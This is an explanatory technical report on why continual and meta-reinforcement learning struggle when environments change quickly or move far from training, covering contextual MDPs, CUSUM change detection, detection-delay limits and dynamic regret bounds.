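# Why continual and meta-reinforcement learning fail when the environment changes quickly or very differently

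## Continual and meta-reinforcement learning, and what they assume about change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to steer robots, time traffic signals, match drivers with riders and recommend films. Much of its theory concerns an environment that always responds to actions in the same way, which real environments seldom do. Tyres wear, demand shifts with the season and motors fail, so behaviour that earned a high reward last week may earn a low one now.

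Continual reinforcement learning handles a changing environment by keeping the agent learning for as long as it runs. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent beforehand under many different conditions, so that it can adapt to new ones from little experience. Both depend on assumptions about how conditions change, and designers often build these assumptions into the training procedure without stating them. The methods run into trouble, for different reasons, when conditions change too quickly for the agent to follow and when they become unlike anything training covered.

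The more common practice is to do neither. Engineers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has degraded, an approach that Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call "train-then-fix". They give four reasons why the world changes after deployment. The agent's own actions can change it, as when a recommender system shifts its users' tastes. Seasons, ageing hardware and new regulations change it from outside. The people who run the system revise their goals. And a large enough world eventually produces situations that no finite training phase contained. Some tasks need no further learning, though. Researchers have solved checkers, so a frozen program can play it perfectly.

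### The Markov decision process and its context

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a start state to an end or reset. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

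*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists conditions under which reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the right values. One is that neither the transition function P nor the reward function R depends on time. If either does, the usual convergence guarantee no longer applies.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) describes an environment that can behave in several ways by adding a variable c, the context. The model is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of possible contexts, S and A are the states and actions shared by all contexts, and M assigns to each c an ordinary MDP with its own transition function, reward function and distribution of start states. The motivating example is a website that has no record of who is visiting, although visitors behave differently according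 to age, gender and device. For a robot, the context might be the friction of the floor or the weight of its payload, and for a traffic signal, the rate at which cars arrive.

One could instead treat the context c as part of the state and work with a single larger MDP. Hallak and colleagues advise against this because the context in their setting never changes during an episode, so the larger model would consist of separate chains with zero probability of moving between them, and it would generalise less well.

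If the agent can observe the context c, it can learn a policy for each context. The problem is harder when c is hidden. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) shows that the problem is then a special kind of partially observable MDP, a model in which the agent sees only part of the true state. The full state is the pair of c and s, but the agent sees only s, its last action and its last reward. The best policy must therefore depend on the history of interaction, or on a sufficient summary of it. One such summary is the agent's belief, its probability distribution over contexts given what it has observed.

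Researchers have built several variants on this base. One is the hidden-parameter MDP, which Run and Ding (2026) name among the older models their field draws on in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. In it, a few unobserved numbers, such as a mass or a length, determine how the system moves, so contexts can vary continuously. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, also let the observations vary with the context and contain irrelevant detail. A driver on a wet street, for example, has to rely on the view through the windscreen, without a reading of the friction between tyre and road.

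A change point is a step at which the context changes. In Padakandla's formulation, one pair of transition and reward functions holds until the first change point, another until the second, and so on. The number of steps between consecutive change points is the dwell time. The context can change as often as every step, and if it never changes, the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. If the context has the same probability h of changing at each step, h is called the hazard rate and the average dwell time is 1/h steps.

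*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) treats two readings of such a model as complementary. Either the environment's rules depend on time, or the rules are permanent and the agent fails to observe something that matters. The first reading suits an agent that keeps relearning its behaviour, and the second suits one that tries to work out which context it is in.

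### Changing the weights, or changing a memory

Most of these agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. When the context changes, the agent can either update its weights or keep them fixed and change a memory or belief that the network takes as input.

In continual reinforcement learning, the agent usually keeps updating its weights from its own experience, because the environment keeps changing or is too large to master. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning. The definition starts with a set of base behaviours, called a basis. For a neural network, each member of the basis could be one setting of the weights. A learning rule picks a member after every new piece of experience. An agent stops learning if there is some possible history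 after which it always behaves like the same member of the basis, and a continual learning agent is one with no such history.

One example of continual reinforcement learning is an environment that contains several MDPs with the same states and actions. At each step, the environment switches to another MDP with probability 0.001, so each one stays active for 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees the state but not which MDP is active, and each MDP has a different best policy. If the agent settles on one policy, a later switch will make that policy suboptimal, so an optimal agent has to keep adapting.

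The definition depends on the choice of basis, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge. A network with frozen weights and a changing memory has stopped learning if the basis is the set of weight settings. If the basis is the set of policies without memory, the same network may never stop learning, because its memory can keep moving it from one such policy to another. The definition determines whether an agent should keep learning, but it sets no limit on how fast the environment changes and does not establish whether the agent can keep up.

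Meta-reinforcement learning does much of its training before deployment. An outer loop samples many contexts and trains the adaptation procedure, while an inner loop uses that procedure to adapt to each context. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that practises in many kitchens so that it can quickly learn the layout of a customer's kitchen and find the pots and spices.

In some methods, the inner loop changes the weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights θ from which a few small updates give a good policy. After one update, the new weights are θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where J is the return the agent estimates from K trial runs in the new context, ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer loop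 then adjusts θ according to how well θ′ performs.

Other methods leave the weights fixed once training is over:

- In RL², from Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, a recurrent network receives every state, action and reward, along with a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its internal state, which it carries from step to step, does the adapting.
- PEARL, from Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, turns past experience into a probability distribution over a variable z that summarises the context. The agent draws one value of z, acts on it for an episode, and then updates the distribution.
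- VariBAD, from Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, updates a belief at every step and feeds the whole belief to the policy, including how uncertain it is. The policy can then weigh the value of finding out more against the reward available now.
- In-context reinforcement learning applies the same idea to models that take in a long record of interaction. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trace it back to RL² and describe a policy whose input is the current state together with that record, which can span several episodes.

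Below, "context" still means the hidden conditions. The literature on in-context learning uses the word for the record that the model reads, which this report calls the agent's history. Run and Ding count an agent as learning in context only if each step leaves its weights unchanged and its history contains evidence that can change what it does next.

### Where the assumptions enter

Beck and colleagues give an objective that covers most of these methods. Call a series of episodes in one context a trial, and write G(i) for the return of episode i. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

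J(θ) = E( G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H) ), with c drawn once from p(c).

Here E is the average over contexts and chance events, p(c) is the distribution of training contexts, K is the first episode that counts towards the score, and H is the end of the trial. The formula relies on three assumptions about change: the trial continues for long enough after the agent has adapted, p(c) describes the contexts the agent will meet, and c stays the same throughout the trial.

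The **dwell time**, which is how long a context lasts, must be much longer than the time the agent takes to adapt. If adapting takes 50 steps, the agent is well adapted 95% of the time when the dwell time is 1,000 steps, but only 17% of the time when it is 60.

The assumption enters the objective through K and H. In its simplest form, MAML updates the weights using data from one episode and scores them on the next, so the score is meaningful only if both episodes take place in the same context. VariBAD adds up reward over a horizon that may cover several episodes, and the longer that horizon, the more an agent gains by spending its early steps identifying its context. Sodhani and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption, that k steps of experience are enough to identify a new context to within a small error. A continual learner has no K or H, but it also needs the data behind an update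 to still describe the environment when the update takes effect.

Designers make this assumption because evidence takes time to collect. Hallak and colleagues point out that an agent inevitably loses some reward in every episode until it has identified the context. If episodes are too short for that, they suggest choosing a policy for its worst-case performance across all contexts. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new context at random at every step, and the different transition and reward functions average out into a single MDP. One fixed policy is then optimal, so the agent has no need to adapt. By the definition of Abel and colleagues, the problem is no longer continual, provided that policy is in the basis.

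**Familiar contexts.** The contexts that the agent meets after training must come from the training distribution p(c) or lie near it. A context is out-of-distribution if p(c) gives it zero or very low probability. A context with zero probability adds nothing to J(θ), so training never directly rewards or penalises what the agent does there. Finn et al. and Rakelly et al. both test on new tasks from the training distribution.

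Designers accept this restriction because it lets the agent adapt quickly. A robot that will only ever work in kitchens can assume there is a stove and concentrate on finding it. Beck and colleagues write that the agent needs less experience when it meets a new context, but needs more data during training and is less general afterwards. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) describe the training material as "distinct yet related tasks", which generally have the same kind of observations and the same episode length. Khetarpal and colleagues add that a stationary distribution of tasks makes for an easier optimisation problem than transfer learning in general.

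"Near" needs a measure of distance. Sodhani and colleagues compare two contexts state by state and action by action. They add the difference in reward to the difference in where the transitions lead, and take the largest total as the distance d_task(c, c′). They then prove that the best achievable values in the two contexts satisfy

|V*(s, c) − V*(s, c′)| ≤ d_task(c, c′) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 100 times the distance, so a small difference at each step can add up to a large one over a long run. The inequality compares the best policy for c with the best policy for c′. It does not by itself bound the loss of an agent that has failed to adapt and still uses the policy for c when the context is c′.

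**The context stays constant** within an episode, or across all episodes of a trial. In the objective, c has no time index, and the environment draws it once, before the first episode.

This assumption shapes how each method treats evidence. Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes with a fixed MDP, and they clear the network's internal state between trials. The network therefore gets no practice at carrying a memory across a change. In VariBAD, the belief after one step becomes the starting point for the next, with no explicit allowance for a change in between. Zintgraf and colleagues draw the contrast themselves: in the general theory of beliefs the hidden state may change over time, whereas the reward and transition functions in their setting are constant for a given task. PEARL goes further and ignores the order of events. For past transitions x₁ to x_N it computes

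q(z | x₁, …, x_N) ∝ Ψ(z | x₁) × Ψ(z | x₂) × … × Ψ(z | x_N),

where each factor Ψ is a bell-shaped curve that represents what one transition indicates about z. Shuffling the transitions leaves the result unchanged, so where a transition falls in the sequence has no bearing on its weight.

All of this is sensible when the context is constant. Every observation then bears on the same unknown quantity, and the order of the observations adds no information about it. Hallak and colleagues also note that constant hidden parameters may allow simpler solutions than a general partially observable MDP would. Run and Ding observe that once the context can change, a stretch of history may be useful, obsolete or misleading, and it may become useful again when an old context returns.

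The assumptions of constancy and long dwell time can fail separately. Suppose a delivery robot picks up a new load at each stop, and each leg of its route is one episode. The load is constant within an episode, but if a leg lasts 20 steps and the robot needs 50 to judge the weight, the dwell time is too short. If a cargo ship's month-long voyage is one episode and the ship takes on ballast halfway through, its controller has plenty of time to adapt before and after the change, but the load isn't constant within the episode. Dropping one assumption may also mean adding another. Sodhani and colleagues allow c to change without marked boundaries between tasks, but they assume that it changes smoothly.

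### Speed and distance

An environment can be difficult because its context changes quickly or because the context moves far from what the agent trained on. Either can happen without the other, but discussions of changing environments often conflate them.

| | Near: training covered contexts like this | Far: training left such contexts out |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow: the context outlasts adaptation by a wide margin** | A car's brakes wear down over a year, within the range on which its controller trained | A company moves a heating controller that trained on offices to a greenhouse, where it stays for years |
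| **Fast: the context changes before or soon after the agent adapts** | A car crosses alternating patches of wet and dry road, each lasting a second or two, and training covered both surfaces | A drone loses part of a propeller in a way that no simulation included, and the damage worsens from one moment to the next |

Speed in this sense depends on the agent. The patches of wet road come quickly for a controller that needs five seconds to estimate friction, and slowly for one that needs a twentieth of a second. Distance is how far a new context is from those covered in training, which can differ from the size of the jump from the previous context. Swapping a motor's wires reverses every movement, which is a very large jump, but the new context is near if the agent also trained on reversed motors. Brakes that wear a little each day make no large jumps, but they can still end up outside the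 range covered in training.

The two kinds of difficulty need different remedies. On the patchy road, the controller may already have a good policy for each surface but must select the right one in time. In the greenhouse, it has enough time but may not have a suitable policy to select.

### The reversed actuator

A small example allows exact calculation. A robot has an actuator, a motor that turns commands into movement, and the actuator is in one of two modes. In normal mode a command to move left moves the robot left. In reversed mode the same command moves it right. The mode is the context, so C has two members, and the robot's states and available commands are the same in both. Three policies are available, with these rewards per step:

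| Policy | Actuator normal | Actuator reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for normal mode | +1 | −1 |
| Policy for reversed mode | −1 | +1 |
| Cautious policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cautious policy might make small movements and correct each one afterwards. It is a robust policy, meaning a fixed policy that does acceptably across a range of contexts without identifying the current one. It receives only half of the best possible reward, but that reward is the same in every mode.

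Each step also yields one sensor reading, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean differs by d between the two modes. With d = 2, a single reading falls on the correct side of the midpoint about 84% of the time. With d = 0.2, the figure is about 54%, so the robot has to combine many readings before it can be confident. When the robot has to infer the mode, it can't see its rewards during the run, because seeing a +1 or −1 would immediately reveal the mode.

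The robot receives readings whatever it does. This simplification makes its task easier, since many real machines have to move, and perhaps move wrongly, before their sensors can detect a change. The robot here never has to take a risky action to get information, so any delay in recognising the mode comes from noise in the readings and from the way the agent processes them.

Speed and distance vary separately in the example. The environment becomes faster in the relative sense if a higher hazard rate shortens the dwell time or a smaller d lengthens the time the robot needs to identify the mode. Distance depends on training. A reversal is near if the robot practised in both modes, but far if it practised only in normal mode, because it may then have no policy for the reversal. A jammed actuator would be a third context, outside training in both cases, and even the cautious policy's 0.5 would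 no longer be guaranteed there.

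## How long it takes to notice that the environment has changed

Suppose the robot's actuator reverses and d = 1, so the mean sensor reading rises by one standard deviation. About 69% of readings now fall on the "reversed" side of the midpoint between the two means, but about 31% fell there before the reversal too. If the robot switched policy after every reading on that side, it would switch wrongly on about a third of steps before any reversal. Waiting for near-certainty would make this mistake rare, but the robot would then drive the wrong way for a long time after a real reversal. Every agent faces this trade-off, because a hidden change shows up only in the readings that follow it, and each noisy reading provides only a little evidence.

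Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace the study of how to detect changes quickly to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. The same problem now also arises in aircraft navigation, radar and pollution monitoring.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It needs two probability distributions, p₀ for readings before the change and p₁ for readings after it. For each reading x it computes the log-likelihood ratio

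ℓ = ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ),

which is positive if the reading is more probable after the change than before. A single ℓ can easily have the wrong sign. Its average, however, is negative before the change and positive after it, a property on which the textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* bases all its methods. CUSUM therefore adds the values up, and resets the sum W to zero whenever it would go negative:

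W ← max(0, W + ℓ), starting from W = 0.

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

For the robot, let the mean reading be 0 in normal mode and d in reversed mode. Then ℓ = d(x − d/2), which for d = 1 is simply x − 0.5. Six made-up readings show how the sum behaves:

| Actuator | Reading x | Evidence ℓ | Sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
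| Normal | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reversed | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.2 |

Without the reset, the sum would fall by an average of 0.5 per step while the actuator worked normally. After 1,000 such steps it would be near −500, and after a reversal it would need about another 1,000 steps to return to zero. The reset discards that old evidence. An agent that keeps a belief can get a similar effect by including a hazard rate.

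### The shortest possible delay

After the change, the average of ℓ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the new distribution and the old one. It measures how much evidence one step supplies, in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Let γ be the mean number of steps between false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established the limit on how quickly any test can react:

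detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements in language model text, explains the formula in terms of information. To keep false alarms γ steps apart, a detector has to collect ln(γ) nats of information before it stops. Each observation supplies D nats, so the detector needs about ln(γ)/D observations.

The logarithm appears because long runs of misleading evidence are rare. If nothing has changed, the probability that a sum started at a given step ever reaches h is at most e^(−h). As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, CUSUM is equivalent to starting a fresh test at every step and stopping as soon as any of them reaches h. Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least e^h, so setting the threshold h to ln(γ) keeps that mean at or above γ. Evidence that arrives at D nats per step takes about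 ln(γ)/D steps to reach that threshold. Lorden also showed that no other rule does better once γ is large.

The delay in this result is the worst-case delay, which is the average delay after the least favourable earlier readings. For CUSUM, those are readings that leave W at zero when the change comes. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) recounts a stronger result that holds for any γ. Among all rules whose false alarms are at least γ steps apart on average, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay.

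The limit also applies to agents that have no explicit detector. A recurrent network that switches behaviour in response to its readings is following some stopping rule, whatever happens inside it. Better training can shorten its delay towards the limit, but to go lower, the agent needs more informative readings or has to accept more false alarms.

### Delay in the reversed actuator

When both distributions are normal with variance 1, D = d²/2. With one false alarm in 10,000 steps, ln(γ) is about 9.2, and the formula gives these delays:

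| Difference d | Evidence per step D | Delay in steps | Time in wrong mode, dwell time 200 | Time in wrong mode, dwell time 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 205 | Delay exceeds dwell time | Delay exceeds dwell time |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 9% | 46% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 1% | 5% |

The last two columns divide the delay by the dwell time. In the middle row, the robot has a perfect policy for each mode and the best possible detector, but with a dwell time of 40 steps it averages only about 0.08 reward per step, compared with 0.5 for the cautious policy.

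If the robot accepted more false alarms, at a rate of one in 100 steps, the delay for d = 1 would halve to about 9 steps. But each false alarm would put the robot in the wrong mode for about 9 steps, until the test corrected it. With a dwell time of 40, the robot would lose about 23% of its time to late detection and 9% to false alarms, a total of 32% instead of 46%.

These figures are approximate because Lorden's formula keeps only the leading term, and it becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. A finer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund accounts for the resets and for how far W overshoots the threshold. With false alarms 10,000 steps apart, it gives a delay of about 15 steps instead of 18 for d = 1, and about 114 instead of 205 for d = 0.3. Lorden's formula is therefore fairly accurate for clear changes but overestimates the delay for faint ones.

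The calculation is least reliable when the context changes often. Lorden's theory assumes a single change, after which the new conditions last as long as the test needs. If the actuator has a hazard rate of 1/40, more than a third of contexts end within 18 steps. The sum may then start to fall before it reaches the threshold, so the robot misses the change. The calculation also treats readings as independent, but a gust of wind can push ten readings in a row the same way. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Tze Leung Lai extended the limit to dependent readings in 1998, replacing D with the long-run rate at which evidence accumulates.

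### Large changes are easier to notice

Because D grows with the square of d, a change ten times as large takes about a hundredth of the time to detect, though it may be harder to handle once detected. A jammed actuator might give such odd readings that the robot recognises a fault within two steps, yet the robot may have no policy for a jam. Slight wear may need only a small correction, but the evidence for it can take hundreds of steps to build up.

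This holds only if the test is designed for the right sort of change. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends subtracting half the expected shift from each reading, as the robot's test does, and warns that a test tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa. If the robot's threshold stays at 9.2 but its designers expected d = 1, a shift of 3 takes about 4 steps to detect instead of 2. The delay is much longer if they expected d = 3 and the shift is 1. The average reading after the change then still counts as evidence against a change, so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of high readings, which takes roughly 130 steps. The designers may have no p₁ at all for a context that training left out.

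The divergence D also doesn't necessarily reflect how much a change affects reward. A new camera lens might alter every reading without changing the best policy, and a small shift in a patient's response to a drug might matter a great deal even if it barely shows in the data.

### Detectors inside learning agents

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) built a version of CUSUM into a reinforcement learning agent in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. For each context it has encountered, the agent stores a policy and a model that predicts the next state and reward. At every step, it uses a log-likelihood ratio to measure how much better each stored model predicted the latest outcome than the current model did, and adds the result to a running sum for that stored model. When a sum passes a threshold, the agent switches to the policy for that model's context.

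An unknown context has no stored model, so Alegre and colleagues detect it with an extra sum that grows when the current model's predictions are off by more than a set margin, about two standard deviations in their robot tests. If this sum is the first to pass the threshold, the agent creates a new model, starts its new policy as a copy of the old one, and deletes the simulated experience it had generated for the previous context.

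They tested the agent on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 measured quantities. The changes included a headwind, a new target speed, disabled joints and a joint whose torque was reversed, much like the actuator above. Their threshold was 100 nats, or a false alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. For the actuator with d = 1, that threshold would delay detection by 200 steps. In Half-Cheetah, the sums crossed it within a few steps, so each step must have added tens of nats. A simulator with many precise measurements can provide that much information per step, but a machine with noisy sensors may not.

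In the fastest test, the context changed every 25 steps, and the agent's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that was told of every change immediately. However, the agent had already trained in these contexts, and it updated its models only once every 250 steps. The test therefore shows that the agent can quickly select among policies it already has, since 25 steps left no time to learn a new one. Alegre and colleagues accept this limit by assuming a warm-up period in each new context, and they point out that an adversary can defeat any method if contexts can change arbitrarily fast.

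The analysis of lost reward also assumes that, during the delay, the old policy leads to nearly the same states as the right policy would. The total reward lost to a late switch is then the loss per step times the delay. If the robot falls over during the delay, however, it keeps losing reward after the switch.

They also compared the agent with two meta-learning methods, one that adapts a predictive model through MAML-style weight updates and one that uses a recurrent network. When a random joint failed every 100 steps, the detecting agent earned more reward, though its results varied more. When they introduced contexts unlike those in training in a simple maze, the meta-learners did badly, while the detecting agent's performance dipped briefly and then recovered because it could start a new model.

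Physical robots are a harder test, since their sensors are noisier and their motion never quite matches the model. Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, replace the hard threshold with a probability. A neural network, frozen after training, turns the robot's state and command into a set of features. A small linear layer uses them to predict how the motion will differ from basic physics, and the method re-estimates this layer at every step. It also computes the probability that the dynamics have just changed,

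πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π),

where π is the assumed probability of a change at any step and Λ is the likelihood ratio for the latest prediction error. With π = 0.05, their setting, Λ has to reach 19 before a change is as likely as not. A larger π speeds up the reaction and causes more false resets. The method tracks several possible histories of changes at once, and in those where a change has just occurred it reduces its confidence in the old estimates.

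Yadav and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole and, every 40 steps, either pushed the cart or cut the masses by 10%. The cumulative prediction error was 24.0 with no updating and 10.3 with continual updating. Adding change detection to the continual updating reduced it to 5.8. The detected changes lined up closely with the interventions.

A real four-rotor drone then flew a figure of eight with a swinging load, which it released in mid-flight. In the hardest setting, with a 175-gram load at 2.5 metres per second, the typical tracking error was 26.9 cm with a fixed physics model, 13.5 cm with continual updating and 12.0 cm with detection added. Most of the improvement over the whole flight therefore came from updating. Detection mattered more just after the release, when the drone with detection settled fastest. A detected change also falls far short of a full reset, because each flagged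 step removes only about 0.6% of the old confidence at the published setting. Halving that confidence through detection alone would take about 115 flagged steps. Each flight had only one release, so the experiment tests a sudden change but not a rapid series of them.

### What makes the delay longer in practice

Because d is the size of the change divided by the standard deviation of the readings, doubling the noise halves d. This quadruples the delay, from 18 steps to 74 in the actuator example.

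Delayed rewards make a change take longer to detect. If a change affects only the rewards, and each reward arrives 30 steps after the action that earned it, the first 30 steps after the change contain no evidence of it. The delay given by Lorden's formula is added to those 30 steps.

Computation can also add to the delay. A controller that acts 30 times a second is three steps behind if it takes a tenth of a second to process each reading. ARCADE avoids this because predicting and updating took only about 7.6 milliseconds per step, with 33 milliseconds between commands. Tracking 30 possible histories instead of 5 hardly changed that time. But the drone sent its data over Wi-Fi to a separate computer with a powerful graphics card, and Yadav and colleagues caution that small onboard processors might be too slow.

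The agent's actions also determine how much evidence it gets. In the actuator example, readings were informative whatever the robot did, but a real robot that stands still learns nothing about which way its motor turns. In general, D is an average over the states and actions the agent visits, and only those in which the two contexts behave differently contribute to it. If the robot moves on one step in ten and its readings are informative only then, D falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the delay rises from 18 steps to 184. If it moves on every step but its movements are half as large, and the signal shrinks in proportion, the delay is 74 steps. Moving cautiously after a change can therefore delay its detection, even when the change makes caution necessary.

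Sometimes a missed change does no harm. Alegre and colleagues' agent never learned to tell a headwind from calm air, because the wind barely affected how Half-Cheetah moved and one policy worked well in both conditions.

An agent that needs to detect a change can choose its actions partly for the evidence they provide. Yadav and colleagues' guarantee that uncertainty shrinks again after a change holds only if the robot's features keep varying in every direction. They checked this on a one-minute flight, where the features still varied about a thirteenth as much in the least varied direction as in the most varied one. A drone hovering in place would probably produce much less variation.

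Alegre and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Banerjee, Liu and How (2017), that uses two thresholds and the divergence between the contexts' transition models to decide when to switch policy. Between the two thresholds, an agent that suspects a change but is not yet sure can try actions whose results would differ most between the contexts. The method needs to know the dynamics of every context in advance. Such test actions can also reduce reward or carry risk, and *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (2025) belongs to a branch of statistics on choosing them with a limited budget.

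## What regret bounds say about following a changing environment

A short detection delay is enough only if the agent already has a good policy for the new context. Otherwise it loses more reward while it learns one. In learning theory, regret bounds describe how small the total loss from detection and learning can be when the agent knows nothing about the contexts in advance. They relate this loss to the length of the run and the amount of change.

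### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Suppose a run has M episodes of H steps each, or T = M × H steps in all. Dynamic regret compares the agent with one that always follows the best policy for the current episode:

dynamic regret = Σₘ ( V*ₘ − Vₘ ),

where V*ₘ is the highest expected return available in episode m and Vₘ is the expected return of the agent's policy. The older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. If the robot's actuator spends half its time in each mode, the cautious policy is the best of the three fixed policies, so a robot that always uses it has a static regret of zero. Its dynamic regret is 0.5 per step, because the right policy for each mode would earn 1.

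The variation budget D measures how much the environment changes over the run. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it as

D = Σₘ Σₕ ( max |rₘ₊₁,ₕ(s, a) − rₘ,ₕ(s, a)| + max ‖Pₘ₊₁,ₕ(· | s, a) − Pₘ,ₕ(· | s, a)‖₁ ).

Here r and P are the average reward and the transition probabilities at step h of an episode. Each maximum is taken over all states and actions, and the double bars sum the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities. In this section, D does not mean the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and W below is a length of time, not the CUSUM sum. If the actuator reverses between two episodes, two probabilities change by 1 each, which adds 2 to the budget for every step of the episode, or 20 for a ten-step episode.

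The budget adds up the sizes of the changes between consecutive episodes, so one change of size 1 uses as much of it as a thousand changes of size 0.001. It therefore combines how often the environment changes with how far it moves each time. Because it includes only differences between consecutive episodes, it doesn't measure how far the environment is from the training contexts.

### The block argument

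*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) derives the basic regret rate for the multi-armed bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. The agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. The paper constructs an environment that is hard for every agent.

Suppose a run is divided into blocks of W steps. In each block, one action has an average reward of 1/2 + ε and all the others have 1/2. That action is chosen at random, independently for each block, so nothing the agent learned in earlier blocks helps.

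As in change detection, the evidence per step grows with the square of the difference, so the agent needs about 1/ε² steps to find the better action. If ε = 1/√W, that is the whole block. The agent then misses the better action for much of the block and loses about W × ε = √W. With T/W blocks, the total loss is

(T/W) × √W = T/√W.

Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but they also use more of the budget. Each of the T/W changes costs ε = 1/√W, which adds up to T/W^(3/2). This can't exceed D, so the shortest possible block is W = (T/D)^(2/3), and the regret is about

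T / (T/D)^(1/3) = T^(2/3) D^(1/3).

The average loss per step is therefore about (D/T)^(1/3). For a run of T = 1,000,000 steps, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Variation budget D | Block length W | Size of each change | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewards in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can never lose more than 1 per step. In the last row, the change grows in proportion to time, and the bound guarantees nothing beyond that limit. Besbes and colleagues prove more generally that if D grows in proportion to T, the worst-case regret does too, and no agent's average performance approaches the best possible, however long it runs. An environment with a fixed hazard rate and changes of a fixed size is one such case.

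Even a little change greatly increases regret. In a constant environment, good algorithms have a regret of about √T, or 1,000 over a million steps. A change budget of 1 over the entire run raises this to 10,000. Because of the cube root, halving the average loss requires an environment that changes only an eighth as much per step.

Mao and colleagues extended the lower bound to MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. For any algorithm, there is a changing MDP in which the dynamic regret is at least a constant times

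S^(1/3) A^(1/3) D^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3).

Their proof also divides the run into segments. Each segment's MDP is hard to learn even on its own, and the transitions change between segments so that earlier experience is useless. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the factors for S, A and H multiply to about 46, which raises the average loss in the first row of the table from 0.01 to 0.46. This calculation again ignores constants, so it illustrates how the bound grows with the size of the problem but doesn't predict a particular agent's loss. Mao and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret matches the bound except for a factor of H^(1/3) and some logarithms.

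*Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) proves a steeper lower bound on regret for agents that account for risk as well as average reward. The bound has the same dependence on D, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

### Restarts and sliding windows

The simplest way to follow a changing environment is to forget on a schedule. An agent can reset its estimates at regular intervals, use only data from a sliding window of recent steps, or give data less weight as it ages. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that all three approaches achieve the best possible regret rate for bandits with a given variation budget.

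Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, split the regret of a sliding window of W steps into two parts. Leaving out the number of features that describe an action, the regret is about

W × D + T/√W.

The first term is the regret from stale data, since every change distorts the agent's estimates until the old data leave the window W steps later. The second is the regret from noise, which is larger when the agent has fewer data to average. The two terms are equal at W = (T/D)^(2/3), the block length from the lower bound, and each is then T^(2/3) D^(1/3). Cheung and colleagues studied linear bandits, in which the reward is a linear function of known features. Later work found an error in the analysis of such windows for that setting, and the corrected rate is D^(1/4) T^(3/4), which is worse, as *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior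 Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) reports.

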